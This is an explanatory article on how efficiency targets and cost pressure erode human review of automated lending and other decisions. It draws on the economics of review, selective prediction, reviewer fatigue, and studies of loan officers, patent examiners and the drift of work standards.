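# Cost pressure and the erosion of human review of automated decisions

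## Human review of automated decisions and what it costs

Human review of automated decisions means having people check decisions that software makes or recommends, either before or after they take effect. Each decision concerns a single case, such as a loan application, a suspicious payment, an insurance claim, or a change to a program's code. Banks now use such software, much of it artificial intelligence (AI), almost everywhere, and they still pay people to review some of its output. Managers decide how much to review, and they reconsider that decision whenever someone looks for savings.

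### One application, from score to decision

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications for personal loans in a week (the figures here are invented). One comes from a self-employed electrician who wants £8,000 over four years. The lender's software reads her form, requests her borrowing history from a credit bureau, and calculates a score, in this case the estimated probability that she will fail to repay. The software approves loans with scores below 4% and refuses those above 15%. It passes the rest to an underwriter, an employee who decides whether to lend. Lenders call this a referral. That week the software approves 620 applications, refuses 230 and refers 150.

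The electrician scores 9%, mostly because her income dropped last spring. The underwriter asks for tax returns and bank statements, learns that she spent three months off work with a broken wrist, and approves the loan. *What does it mean if my loan application has been referred?*, an explanation for customers from the UK lender Novuna Personal Finance, similarly says that extra information may let the lender accept someone the system might otherwise have turned down. It adds that a referral does not always mean a slower answer, since the wait depends partly on how fast the applicant replies.

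With some lending software, a lender can remove or restore human review of loan applications by changing a setting, without rebuilding the system. HES FinTech's *What determines the process*, part of a manual for lending software, lists a "verification" setting with two values. On "Manual", an employee must open each application before the software scores it, and either approve it, ask the borrower for updates or decline it. On "None", the application skips that step. A separate setting covers underwriting, and on "Auto" the system approves the application on the requested terms if it finds a suitable product.

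### Where a person can stand

A person can occupy four places in a process like this one.

The most expensive form of human review is approval of every case. The software prepares or recommends a decision, and nothing takes effect until a person signs. Mortgage lending often works this way. The Canadian bank TD (2026) announced in May that an AI system would sort applicants' documents, calculate income, look for discrepancies and write a summary memo for a human underwriter.

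Having people review only the exceptions is cheaper, because the software settles the easy cases. The electrician's referral is one such exception. The arrangement depends heavily on the software referring the right cases. If it gives a fraudulent application a score of 2%, no underwriter will open the file.

A lender can also have reviewers take a sample of loan applications that the software has already approved or refused and decide them again from scratch. This happens too late to stop a bad loan, but the lender learns how often the software errs. If the sample is chosen at random, the review is called a random audit.

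The last kind of review is the appeal, in which a refused applicant asks for a person to look again. Appeals cost little because few people make them, but they give a lopsided view of the software's mistakes because applicants complain about wrongful refusals and hardly ever about loans that the lender should not have granted.

Most lenders could use several of these at once, and at least one supervisor wants banks to. Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* carried remarks from an interview with Ruta Merkeviciute, head of digital finance at the European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes rules for banks in the European Union. She said people should check the results of AI credit assessments, and she wanted such checks at many points along a chain of AI processes as well as at its end.

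### Amounts and standards of review

A firm's review rate is the share of its automated decisions that a person checks. Its automation rate, which machine learning papers call "coverage", is the share that take effect before a person checks them. If the invented lender refers 150 of its 1,000 decisions to a person, checks 20 automatic decisions afterwards and hears 10 appeals, all on different files, its review rate is 18% (180 decisions) and its automation rate is 85% (850 decisions). The rates add up to more than 100% because 30 decisions count in both, so a reader can't calculate one rate from the other alone.

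Neither rate measures whether the checking is any good. Review is effective when the reviewer has the time, information and authority to change the outcome, and sometimes does change it. Otherwise the check the firm records is nominal. The electrician's underwriter had her tax returns and the authority to approve her application. An underwriter with ninety seconds, the score and an "approve" button would have added little more than a signature to the file.

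Deloitte's *AI Workforce Transformation* calls this second kind of oversight "ceremonial". Deloitte, which sells advice on the problem, illustrates it with a hypothetical bank where software recommends approving or referring personal loans. Over eighteen months, the analysts' override rate (the share of recommendations they reverse) falls sharply while the model's accuracy figures hold steady, and no alarm goes off. The analysts have stopped thinking about borderline cases, including a group of applicants for whom human review used to catch a recurring bias. A low override rate alone does not prove that reviewers have stopped thinking, because a careful reviewer of very good software would also seldom reverse it.

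An efficiency target is a goal for cost, headcount or output per worker that does not include the quality of review, such as "forty files per underwriter per day" or "cut the cost of each application by a tenth". A floor is a minimum amount or standard of human review that an organisation sets in advance and that managers may not go below to save money.

People easily confuse a floor with the confidence threshold and the staffing plan, which also determine how many cases a person sees. The confidence threshold is the score at which software stops deciding alone, such as the lender's 4% and 15%. The number of cases it sends to a person depends on the model. If the lender retrains its software on newer data and the new version gives fewer middling scores, referrals could drop from 150 a week to 60, even though the cut-offs stay the same and no manager chose less review. The staffing plan depends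 on the budget. If the lender loses an underwriter to a hiring freeze, the rest must work faster, or somebody must narrow the band between the cut-offs until the remaining staff can handle the referrals. A floor of, say, 100 full reviews a week would hold in both situations. After the retraining, the lender would have to review 40 more files that the software was ready to settle alone.

### What review costs and why firms pay for it

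If each of the lender's 180 weekly checks takes 40 minutes, the lender needs 120 hours of underwriters' time a week. At £30 an hour, including overheads, that costs £3,600 a week, or about £187,000 a year.

First Internet Bank of Indiana used to spend eight to ten hours on the compliance review of each applicant for a loan under the US Small Business Administration's programme, according to PYMNTS's *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (2026). With AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little direction, the review takes less than an hour. The bank estimates that using agents frees 24,300 staff hours a year across four kinds of compliance work, roughly the work of thirteen or fourteen full-time employees. Its chief executive wants to use those hours to do twice as much business. These are the bank's own estimates, but they give an idea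 of how much it costs to have people review loan files by hand.

Review also causes delay, and much of that burden falls on the customer. PYMNTS also describes a pilot at Customers Bank in which AI helped close selected commercial loans in seven days instead of the usual 30 to 60. In early results at TD, preparing a mortgage memo took under three minutes, down from an average of 15 hours, and the bank expects a lower "unit cost on adjudication" as a result. TD does not separate working time from waiting time in that average, so the saving in wages may be much smaller than the saving in time.

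Checking AI's work can also cancel out the savings from using it. Patrick Hall, chief AI officer at George Washington University's business school, gave the example in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* (2026) of an agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who then spends 11 hours verifying them. The bank would have saved time, and probably money, by having the person do the job without the agent.

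Firms pay for human review partly because software makes mistakes that a person can catch. A model may misread a document or lack the fact that explains an unusual income. In fraud detection it may flag an honest customer, and Merkeviciute listed such false alarms among the EBA's concerns. Some laws and supervisors also require human involvement, and a bank that leaves too much to AI may have to pay for the consequences. Bhavi Mehta, a partner at the consultancy Bain, told Insurance Journal that wrong outputs without proper control can bring significant regulatory exposure.

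Human review also lets customers explain circumstances, such as a broken wrist, that are missing from the credit bureau's file and that no extra computation would find there. It helps the lender improve its model too. An underwriter who keeps reversing the software's decisions on self-employed applicants has found a fault in the model, and fixing it improves thousands of decisions that no person will ever see.

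### A monthly cost and an invisible benefit

A lender's monthly accounts show its underwriters' wages but not most of what the underwriters achieve. If they turn down two loans a week that would each have lost £5,000, the lender spends £3,600 to save £10,000, but the accounts don't show the saving because the loans were never made. The accounts also don't show the complaints and regulatory fines that the underwriters prevented.

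Stopping the review would make the accounts look better at first. The £3,600 would disappear from the next month's costs, while the extra bad loans would take a year or more to go unpaid. By then they would be mixed in with all the other bad loans, and a manager could as easily blame rising unemployment or a poor batch of applicants. Hall argues that there is "always a commercial incentive" to remove the people, because running both the agents and the people costs more than running the agents alone. In American Banker, he adds that those who promote an AI project have reason to leave the hours of human checking out of its success story. The firm still pays for those hours, but omitting them can make the case for the project look stronger than it is.

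Review that does no good can also survive, because the monthly accounts do not show how many bad loans were stopped. They would look the same whether the underwriters stopped two a week or none. A manager who cuts review therefore cannot tell from the ordinary figures whether the cut destroys something valuable or ends a waste. Finding out requires measuring the difference, which itself costs money.

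### How banks described the human role in 2026

Banks' statements from 2026 mostly say that AI helps prepare decisions and people make them, though many banks expect that to change. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is a survey conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises the conduct of British financial firms. Of the firms that responded, 80% had deployed AI agents and 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, according to 凤凰网财经's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Financial Times's coverage. The same article lists JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater among the institutions that do not let AI make trading decisions on its own. Only about 100 firms completed the full survey, so the 2% represents about two firms, and the answers are self-reported and depend on what each firm means by autonomy.

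*Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports on a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries by FT Longitude, SAS and Microsoft. All but one of the banks used AI in credit and risk decisions, and 76% expected AI to make such decisions autonomously at scale by 2031. SAS and Microsoft sell such systems, so the forecast warrants some caution.

Bankers disagree about what people should do in the meantime. Aurelio Maccario, head of group risk management at UniCredit, told the survey's researchers that governance means setting the boundaries and rules first, after which "you are ready to run". Yet 42% of the banks in Gibson's article had no defined "kill switch" for a model that crosses its boundaries. Ryan Hildebrand, chief innovation officer at Bankwell Bank in Connecticut, put more weight on the individual case. He wants accountable people in risk and credit, where he thinks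 they still know more than the software about what is going on, and he worries about managers outsourcing judgements they should make themselves.

Someone can be accountable for a decision without reviewing it. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, considered overall accountability more important than having a "human in the loop", meaning a person who takes part in each decision. Financial institutions seem more attached to the idea than regulators are. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 60% of traditional financial institutions named the loss of human oversight as a leading risk of AI, compared with 42% of regulators.

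Many of the same institutions plan to employ fewer people. Insurance Journal reported that Standard Chartered intends to cut more than 15% of its corporate-function roles by 2030 and that HSBC is considering cutting around 20,000 jobs. Neither figure is specific to reviewers, and Sebastien de Brouwer of the European Banking Federation doubts that cuts on this scale will happen, since labour shortages and strong unions may push European banks to retrain staff instead. Alain Otaegui, a policy expert at the EBA, said that banks automating identity checks and fraud detection must keep "at least some minimum level of human on the loop", meaning people who watch the process and can step in. Nordea, which plans to cut up to 1,500 jobs as it shifts work to AI, promised "appropriate human oversight in critical processes", but neither Nordea nor Otaegui quantified the oversight they described.

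## When a review is worth its cost

A review is worth doing when it prevents more loss than it costs. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) turns this into a rule for a single case. The paper concerns software that reads invoices, bank statements and loan papers, where a firm must decide which extracted figures a person should check. The rule works equally well for a loan application or a suspicious payment.

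### The loss rule

The rule uses four quantities:

- q, the chance that the software is right about the case
- L, the loss if a wrong decision goes through
- c, the cost of one review
- r, the chance that the decision is still wrong after a review, because reviewers overlook errors and sometimes introduce them

If the firm accepts the software's decision unchecked, it expects to lose (1 − q)L. If it pays for a review, it expects to lose c + rL, which is the price of the review plus the loss from the errors that remain. Review is the cheaper choice when c + rL is less than (1 − q)L. Dividing by L and rearranging gives the rule:

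review when q < 1 − r − c/L

Suppose reviewed decisions are still wrong 2% of the time, a review costs $10 and an error costs $2,000 (invented figures). Then c/L is 0.005, and the firm should review any case in which the software has less than a 97.5% chance of being right. At 95%, the firm expects to lose $100 without a review and $50 with one ($10 for the reviewer and $40 for remaining errors).

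Suppose the manager who sets the cut-off counts only $200 of the $2,000, because other departments pay the remaining $1,800 for complaints, repair work and a fine two years later. With L at $200, c/L is 0.05 and the cut-off drops to 93%. The 95% case now seems to cost $10 without review and $14 with it, so the manager skips the review. The firm still loses $100 on average. The manager applied the rule correctly but got the wrong answer because L was too small by a factor of ten. Every other case between 93% and 97.5% also goes unreviewed for this reason.

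Lonkar concludes that no single confidence threshold suits every kind of case. If an error costs less than about $10.20, a $10 review is never worthwhile on these figures, however doubtful the case. The right threshold also depends on the direction of the error. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) studied a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be warm enough on a given day to harm salmon. They assigned penalties of 100 units to a missed warm day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to an expert's review. If the expert never errs, a day predicted to be safe is worth reviewing once the chance of error passes 1%, while a day predicted to be dangerous is worth reviewing only once that chance passes 33%. By the same logic, a lender that counts only its own losses would review approvals made with fairly high confidence but not doubtful refusals,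 since the applicant bears much of the cost of a wrong refusal.

The rule also depends on what kinds of mistakes reviewers make. Lonkar's r is the same for every case, so if the software is 99% likely to be right, a reviewer who leaves 2% of cases wrong would double the errors even if the review were free. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, assume instead that a reviewer catches some share of the software's errors and never changes a correct answer to a wrong one. If that share is 80%, a $10 review against a $2,000 loss is worthwhile up to a q of about 99.4%, compared with 97.5% in Lonkar's version. A firm can't tell which figure to use until it has measured how often its own reviewers fix the software's errors and how often they introduce new ones.

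### Selective prediction and the risk-coverage curve

To apply the rule, a firm needs an estimate of q for each case, which it usually gets from the software's confidence score. Machine learning researchers call it selective prediction when a model answers only the cases it is confident about. The idea goes back to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 published the best rule for rejecting doubtful cases. *SelectiveNet* (2019) credits the risk-coverage curve, the standard graph of the trade-off, to 2010 work by Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener.

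To draw the curve, a researcher takes cases whose correct answers are known, ranks them by the model's confidence, and calculates the error rate among the most confident tenth, then the most confident fifth, and so on until the model answers every case. The horizontal axis shows the share of cases the model answers, and the vertical axis shows the error rate among them. The curve starts low and climbs to the model's overall error rate if the confidence scores are informative, and is roughly flat if they are worthless. Lonkar notes that a stricter confidence cut-off can never increase the share of cases the model answers, but does not necessarily reduce the error rate. Researchers need data to establish whether it does.

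Two models with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits, with questions such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. On the half of the cases used for tuning, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. On the half of those cases where each model was most confident, GPT-5.4 reached 79.2% and Sonnet 5 reached 83.7%, so Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were right. To meet a reliability target of 76% on fresh cases, assuming reviewers get 90% of their cases right, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its work and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. Gemini-3.1-Pro gave only five different confidence values across all its answers, which left few possible cutoffs for choosing which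 cases to review, and it met the target only when people reviewed every case.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of the field, warns against using Chow's rule when confidence scores are estimated from data and therefore inexact, as they are in most real systems. This warning may be too strong. In the river study, Chow's simple rule cost 0.416 units a day, compared with 0.567 for a more elaborate estimate of the model's errors. Yu and colleagues favour the simple rule when the scores are well calibrated (cases scored at 90% are right about 90% of the time) and the new cases resemble the old.

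"Coverage" on this curve means the automation rate. Risk coverage is the share of the expected harm from wrong decisions that a working check catches. The two are easy to confuse, but when a firm automates more decisions, its coverage rises and its risk coverage often falls.

### An example with 100,000 decisions

Suppose, for illustration, that a firm's software makes 100,000 decisions, of which 2,000 are wrong, and that every error costs the same. The firm sends the 20,000 most doubtful cases to reviewers, who spend six minutes on each before the decision takes effect. An efficiency drive then cuts this to 10,000 cases and three minutes each.

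| | Before the cut | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Minutes per case | 6 | 3 |
| Review hours | 2,000 | 500 |
| Errors among reviewed cases | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Share of those errors caught | 80% | 60% |
| Errors caught | 1,200 | 600 |
| Risk coverage | 60% | 30% |
| Automation rate | 80% | 90% |
| Error rate among automated cases | 0.6% | 1.1% |

The firm has saved three-quarters of the hours and lost half of the protection. It has saved 1,500 hours and let through 600 more errors, or one for every two and a half hours saved. At £30 an hour, the rate the invented lender paid its underwriters, the cut saves money only if the average error costs less than £75. If the average error costs £200, the firm saves £45,000 in wages and loses £120,000 to the extra errors.

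The risk-coverage curve would show that the error rate among automated cases rose from 0.6% to 1.1%. It would not show that reviews had become shorter, or that reviewers missed 400 of the errors put in front of them, up from 300. In total, 1,400 errors now get through instead of 800.

The example also shows why few firms should review everything. The 10,000 most doubtful cases contain 1,000 errors, the next 10,000 contain 500, and the remaining 80,000 contain another 500. With six-minute reviews that catch 80% of errors, the firm spends 1.25 hours for each error it catches in the most doubtful group, 2.5 hours in the next and 20 hours in the rest. Yu and colleagues prove more generally that if a firm reviews cases from the highest expected saving to the lowest, each extra review saves no more than the one before it, and at some point further reviews save nothing.

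### The economic case for less review

Suppose the firm installs much better software, which makes 200 errors instead of 2,000, distributed in the same way. The 20,000 reviewed cases now contain 150 errors, and the reviewers catch 120. They still need 2,000 hours, so the cost of catching an error rises from £50 to £500. If an average error costs £200, the review used to save £240,000 for £60,000 in wages, and now saves £24,000 for the same wages. Keeping all 20,000 reviews therefore wastes money. The loss rule leads to the same conclusion, because better software puts more cases above the cut-off.

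Even this is generous to the reviewers, since it assumes that they stay as alert when errors are ten times rarer. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, so the cost of verifying very accurate output can rise as the output improves. Yin and colleagues found a similar problem with pay in a mathematical model where a reviewer can always save effort by accepting the software's answer. If the firm pays a fixed amount for each correct result, the minimum payment needed to sustain a given level of effort is inversely proportional to the software's error rate, so a tenth of the errors means ten times the payment. Under more complicated payment schemes based on accuracy, the payment still grows without limit as errors become rarer. Yin and colleagues propose planting known errors among the cases and paying a bonus for catching them. The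 cost of keeping reviewers attentive then no longer depends on how often the software errs, although the firm has to make planted errors that resemble real ones.

Yu and colleagues also show that sending cases to people improves accuracy only if the people are right more often than the software on those cases. In the river study, that required reviewers who were right more than 93% of the time. A reviewer who sees the software's answer first may do worse than the software alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats the software's answer as independent evidence even though both have drawn on the same facts. In this model, beyond a certain level of AI capability, the software does better without such a person. The result depends on how people actually weigh advice, because human judgement would always add something if the person combined the evidence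 perfectly. Chatrath and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone.

Too much review can cost more than none. Yu and colleagues tested one rule that sent 75% of days to an expert and picked up 93% of the model's errors. It cost 1.244 units a day, about twice the 0.596 units of a fully automatic policy that accounted for the different costs of misses and false alarms.

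*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident and gave the uncertain ones to people, along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases well. The result supports withdrawing people from easy cases, but not from hard ones, where human judgement was still valuable.

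So the economic case for less review is sound within limits, and a review rate that made sense for last year's software may be wasteful for this year's. But that case justifies a cut only when the firm has good estimates of q, r and L, and each estimate can be wrong in ways that make less review look better than it is.

### How the estimates go wrong

Confidence scores are least reliable on unfamiliar cases. When Yu and colleagues moved their system to ten other river stations, its estimated chance of error could be too low. A separate check flagged every case as unlike the original data, so the system sent them all to a reviewer. Reviewing everything was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations, but only if reviewers made no mistakes and had unlimited time. A lender entering a new market or a recession has the same problem and needs to check a sample of automated cases to learn its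 current error rate.

People can also overrate the software. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) model a worker who divides limited time among many AI-assisted projects. If the worker judges the AI accurately, a better AI always improves their joint output, partly because the worker can safely spend less time on each project. If the worker overrates the AI, they spend too little time on each project, and over some range a better AI makes the joint output worse. The result is theoretical, but a firm could plausibly make the same mistake by upgrading its model and cutting review to match the improvement it expected rather than the one it got.

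The loss rule applies to one case at a time, so it doesn't account for the growth in volume that cheap automation tends to bring. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications and better screening halves the error rate, the number of harmful approvals rises by half, which leaves the public worse off even though each decision is safer.

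A shortage of reviewers can also distort the calculation. Lonkar treats staff capacity as a limit on the share of cases that a firm can send to review, alongside limits on the error rate for critical facts. If no confidence cut-off satisfies both, Lonkar concludes that the software is not ready to work alone and that the firm must not loosen the cut-off to fit its staff capacity. Under this rule, a lender that loses an underwriter should not respond by letting the software settle more of the doubtful cases.

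### Why weaker reviewers can mean more review

Under the loss rule, worse reviewers mean less review: a higher r lowers the cut-off because there is less point in paying for a check that often fails. Chatrath and colleagues instead looked for the cheapest way for the software and its reviewers together to reach a fixed level of reliability, and found that worse reviewers meant more review.

As a simplified example, suppose software is right on 75% of the cases it keeps, however many it keeps, and the firm needs 80% of all decisions to be right. If reviewers are always right, the firm has to send them 20% of the cases. If they are right 90% of the time, each review improves accuracy less, so the firm has to send them a third. If they are right only 80% of the time, it has to send them every case.

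The clinical audits followed this pattern. Chatrath and colleagues calculated how much review each of the 16 systems needed to meet each of 31 reliability targets, then repeated the calculation under five assumptions about the reviewers.

| Share of reviewed cases that reviewers get right (assumed) | Average share of cases sent to review |
|---|---|
| 80% | 76.3% |
| 85% | 65.1% |
| 90% | 53.0% |
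| 95% | 44.6% |
| 100% | 38.9% |

When reviewers were assumed to have an 80% success rate, 311 of the 496 combinations of system and target sent every case to a person, so the AI saved no review. The success rates were assumptions because no clinicians reviewed the cases for this test, and the exact percentages apply only to these systems and audits. The direction of the results should hold wherever reviewers do better than the software on the cases they receive.

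Which result applies depends on whether the firm may accept more errors to save money. If it may, it can respond to poor reviewers by using fewer of them and accepting the losses. A firm that has to meet a fixed standard can't do this, and the number of reviews it needs depends partly on how good each one is. In the example with 100,000 decisions, shortening reviews from six minutes to three reduced the share of errors caught from 80% to 60%. Under a fixed standard, the firm would have to do more reviews to make up for the errors missed, and it might save no hours.

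## How an efficiency target lowers the standard of review

When managers ask for more files a day, or for the same number from fewer people, reviewers spend less time on each file, though managers rarely tell them to check less carefully. After some months the shorter time becomes normal, and the next budget is based on it.

### From a target to a new norm

According to *Flow-by-Flow*, reviewers can keep up only if V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need review in a given period, L is the time one review takes at the depth the institution requires, and C is the reviewer time available. At 40 minutes each, the invented lender's 180 weekly checks take its underwriters 120 hours. If management asks the same underwriters for 216 checks a week, they can work 24 more hours between them, let files pile up, or cut each check to about 33 minutes.

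At first the underwriters probably stay late to meet the target. After a few weeks they start to skim the bank statements and skip the phone call to the applicant's accountant. Nothing visibly goes wrong. Output per underwriter has risen by 20%, and the manager reads this as a gain in productivity. The finance department plans next year's staffing at the new rate, so the lender doesn't replace underwriters who leave. Although nobody has decided that 33 minutes is enough, new recruits learn the job as a 33-minute review, and the next target starts from there.

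Reviewers may not notice that they are checking less. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who used AI tools said they adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Under time pressure they put finishing the task ahead of understanding how the AI had produced its output, and some realised only afterwards that their attention had slipped. Others deliberately checked low-stakes work less, which can be the right choice under the loss rule. These are self-reports, so they can't show how many errors got through. No single behaviour reliably separated good oversight from bad, so a supervisor watching a reviewer would also have trouble telling them apart.

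### The NatWest lending centre

Oliva and Sterman (2001), in *Cutting Corners and Working Overtime*, built a mathematical model of this process and fitted it to a consumer-lending centre at the British bank NatWest. They used weekly records from June 1994 to May 1995, along with interviews and observation. The core of the model needs three quantities:

- w, the work pressure, meaning the proportion by which the work to be done exceeds what the staff can do in normal hours (0.1 means 10% too much work)
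- S, the standard, meaning the time that staff think a case should take
- T, the time they actually spend on it

The first equation describes how staff respond to pressure:

T = S × exp(−0.64w)

With no excess work, staff spend the standard time. At 10% pressure they spend about 6% less than the standard, and at 20% about 12% less. The second equation describes what happens to the standard when practice falls below it:

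weekly change in S = (T − S) / 19

The standard drifts toward what staff have been doing, with a time constant of about 19 weeks, so if practice dropped to a lower level and stayed there, the standard would fall about 63% of the way to that level in that time. Oliva and Sterman found no matching upward drift. When pressure eased, staff went back to the lowered standard, which did not recover, so a temporary overload could lower it permanently.

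Suppose the invented lender's underwriters behave like NatWest's staff, and the lender cuts their weekly hours from 120 to 109, leaving them with 10% too much work. The time per check drops immediately from 40 minutes to 37.5. This saves less time than the lender cut, so overtime or a backlog must cover the rest. If the lender makes no further cuts, the standard falls to about 36 minutes per check, when the remaining staff can keep up with the work and the pressure disappears.

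But a manager may take the easing pressure as a sign that the team has slack, and cut its hours again. If the lender keeps cutting hours so that pressure stays at 10%, the standard falls by about 0.33% a week, or 16% in a year.

| Time since the first cut | Standard (minutes) | Actual time per check (minutes) | Staff hours per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 40.0 | 40.0 | 120 |
| Just after | 40.0 | 37.5 | 109 |
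| 26 weeks | 36.7 | 34.5 | 100 |
| 1 year | 33.8 | 31.7 | 92 |
| 2 years | 28.5 | 26.7 | 78 |

In every row after the first cut, the team appears to be stretched by 10% and coping. If the lender restored all 120 hours after two years, the equations imply that underwriters would still spend only 28.5 minutes on each check, because by then they would consider that a proper review.

The second year in this example goes beyond the data, which cover a single year at a single site. A year also gives little chance to observe a slow recovery, which may partly explain why none appeared. The staff did lending work without AI, and time per case is only a proxy for quality. Someone checking a software recommendation already has an answer to accept, which could make it easier to cut corners than it was at NatWest. A good tool could also shorten the work without harming it. The direction of the drift seems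 more likely to apply to AI review than the figures 0.64 and 19.

### Whether less time means worse decisions

The NatWest estimates concern time, but shorter reviews matter only if they change reviewers' decisions. Patent examination is a good test of this because a wrongly granted patent may cause no trouble for years. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners at the US Patent Office through more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. Examiners spend 19 hours on an application on average, and each promotion to a higher pay grade cuts the allotted time by about 10–15%.

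The allotted time falls by roughly half between the lowest and highest grades studied. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that this raises the share of applications granted by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points, after adjusting for experience. Examiners with less time searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long to prepare. The applications they granted were also less likely to be approved by the European and Japanese patent offices, which apply similar rules but spend more on each application.

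The design is unusually strong for a study of office work. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, and some promotions raise pay without cutting review time, which helps separate the effect of time from that of seniority. Frakes and Wasserman could not observe which patents were invalid, so they used the foreign offices' decisions as a guide.

The errors ran in one direction because the law requires an examiner to grant a patent unless they can state a reason to reject it, so a hurried search ends in a grant. When people review automated decisions, the software's recommendation is often the default, so a reviewer must find a reason to reverse it but needs none to accept it. If so, time pressure should make reviewers agree with the software more often, whether it approves or refuses, and the override rate would fall, as it did at Deloitte's hypothetical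 bank.

### Measured work crowds out unmeasured work

Economists have a standard explanation for why a speed target reduces care. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered a worker who divides attention among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Their main example was a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill the basic skills being tested.

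A reviewer has a similar choice between closing files (t₁ hours) and looking into doubtful ones (t₂ hours). Suppose the effort depends only on the total, t₁ + t₂, so an hour of either is equally tiring. If the firm pays a bonus for files closed and can't measure care, each hour moved from looking into doubtful files to closing files earns the reviewer more for the same effort. Even a small bonus then leads the reviewer to spend less time on doubtful files, unless conscience prevents it.

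Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best contract can be a fixed wage with no bonus, even when the firm can measure output well. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the reward should be for any other task that competes for the worker's attention. They also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker, with a strong incentive, and the rest to another. For a lender, this would mean exempting the people who investigate doubtful loans from the target for files closed.

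In something close to an experiment, a large American bank changed the pay of about half the small-business loan officers in its New England division in 2005. *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) compares them with the officers who stayed on a fixed salary, using data on more than 30,000 applications and more than 130 officers over two years. Officers on the new scheme received 80% of their old salary plus a bonus. Half of the bonus formula depended on the value of the loans they made, a quarter on the number of loans and a quarter on how quickly they decided.

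The officers made 31% more loans, the loans were 15% larger, and the default rate rose by 24%. The borrowers looked no worse on paper than before. Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that the officers had overlooked unfavourable "soft" information, which comes out in an interview but doesn't fit in a credit file. An officer lost eligibility for the scheme if a later review found more than 5% of approvals unsatisfactory. This check did not prevent the rise in defaults, perhaps because a missed warning in an interview leaves little trace in the paperwork.

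The bank's statistical model of default also stopped predicting which of these officers' loans would fail, though it still worked for the comparison group. Its predictions broke down mostly on loans of unusual size, for which it had little historical data. Weaker human judgement can therefore make the automated part of a lending process less accurate too.

The bonus rewarded lending as well as speed, so it put more pressure on officers' judgment than most reviewers face. A target of forty files a day, for example, does not by itself give an underwriter a financial reason to approve a loan. The bank assigned officers to the two groups by which of two old personnel systems held their records rather than at random, although the groups had looked similar beforehand. Agarwal and Ben-David also cite an experiment with loan officers in India by Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015), in which rewarding volume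 likewise led to more approvals and worse loans.

Automating a lending decision can move the corner-cutting from the decision to the data entry. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* examined loans that depended entirely on recorded data and a cut-off score, made by officers whose pay rose with volume. The officers entered applications several times until the score cleared the cut-off, and loans that had taken more attempts were more likely to default.

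### No credit for the losses that never happened

The multitask argument explains why reviewers hurry, but not why managers, who would presumably rather not lose money, fail to notice and correct it. In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) drew on more than a dozen case studies, mostly of firms trying to improve manufacturing or product development, and found that the firms tended to reward people who rescued failing projects over those who had kept projects from failing.

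Repenning and Sterman call the delay before a shortcut does harm a "grace period." A factory that skips maintenance gains output immediately because its machines keep running, but loses output later when they wear out. Managers can learn the wrong lesson during the grace period. Repenning and Sterman imagine a target that requires six more productive hours per person each week. Workers find two by cutting breaks and web-surfing, and take the other four from training and process improvement. The manager sees output rise by six hours' worth but can't see where the hours came from, and concludes that each person had been idling for six hours a week rather than two. Since pressure appears to have worked, the manager applies more.

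A review team would take the four hours from second looks at doubtful files, and its staff would have reasons to hide this. Engineers at one firm called their weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because each concealed known defects and hoped that somebody else's would come to light first. Similarly, an underwriter who skims bank statements can meet the target by keeping quiet, whereas admitting it would mean confessing to a fault.

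These case studies show how the error can arise in firms with capable managers, but not how common it is. Public spending provides a larger test of whether people get credit for prevention. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared US election returns with government spending on disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing for one, although the paper estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage.

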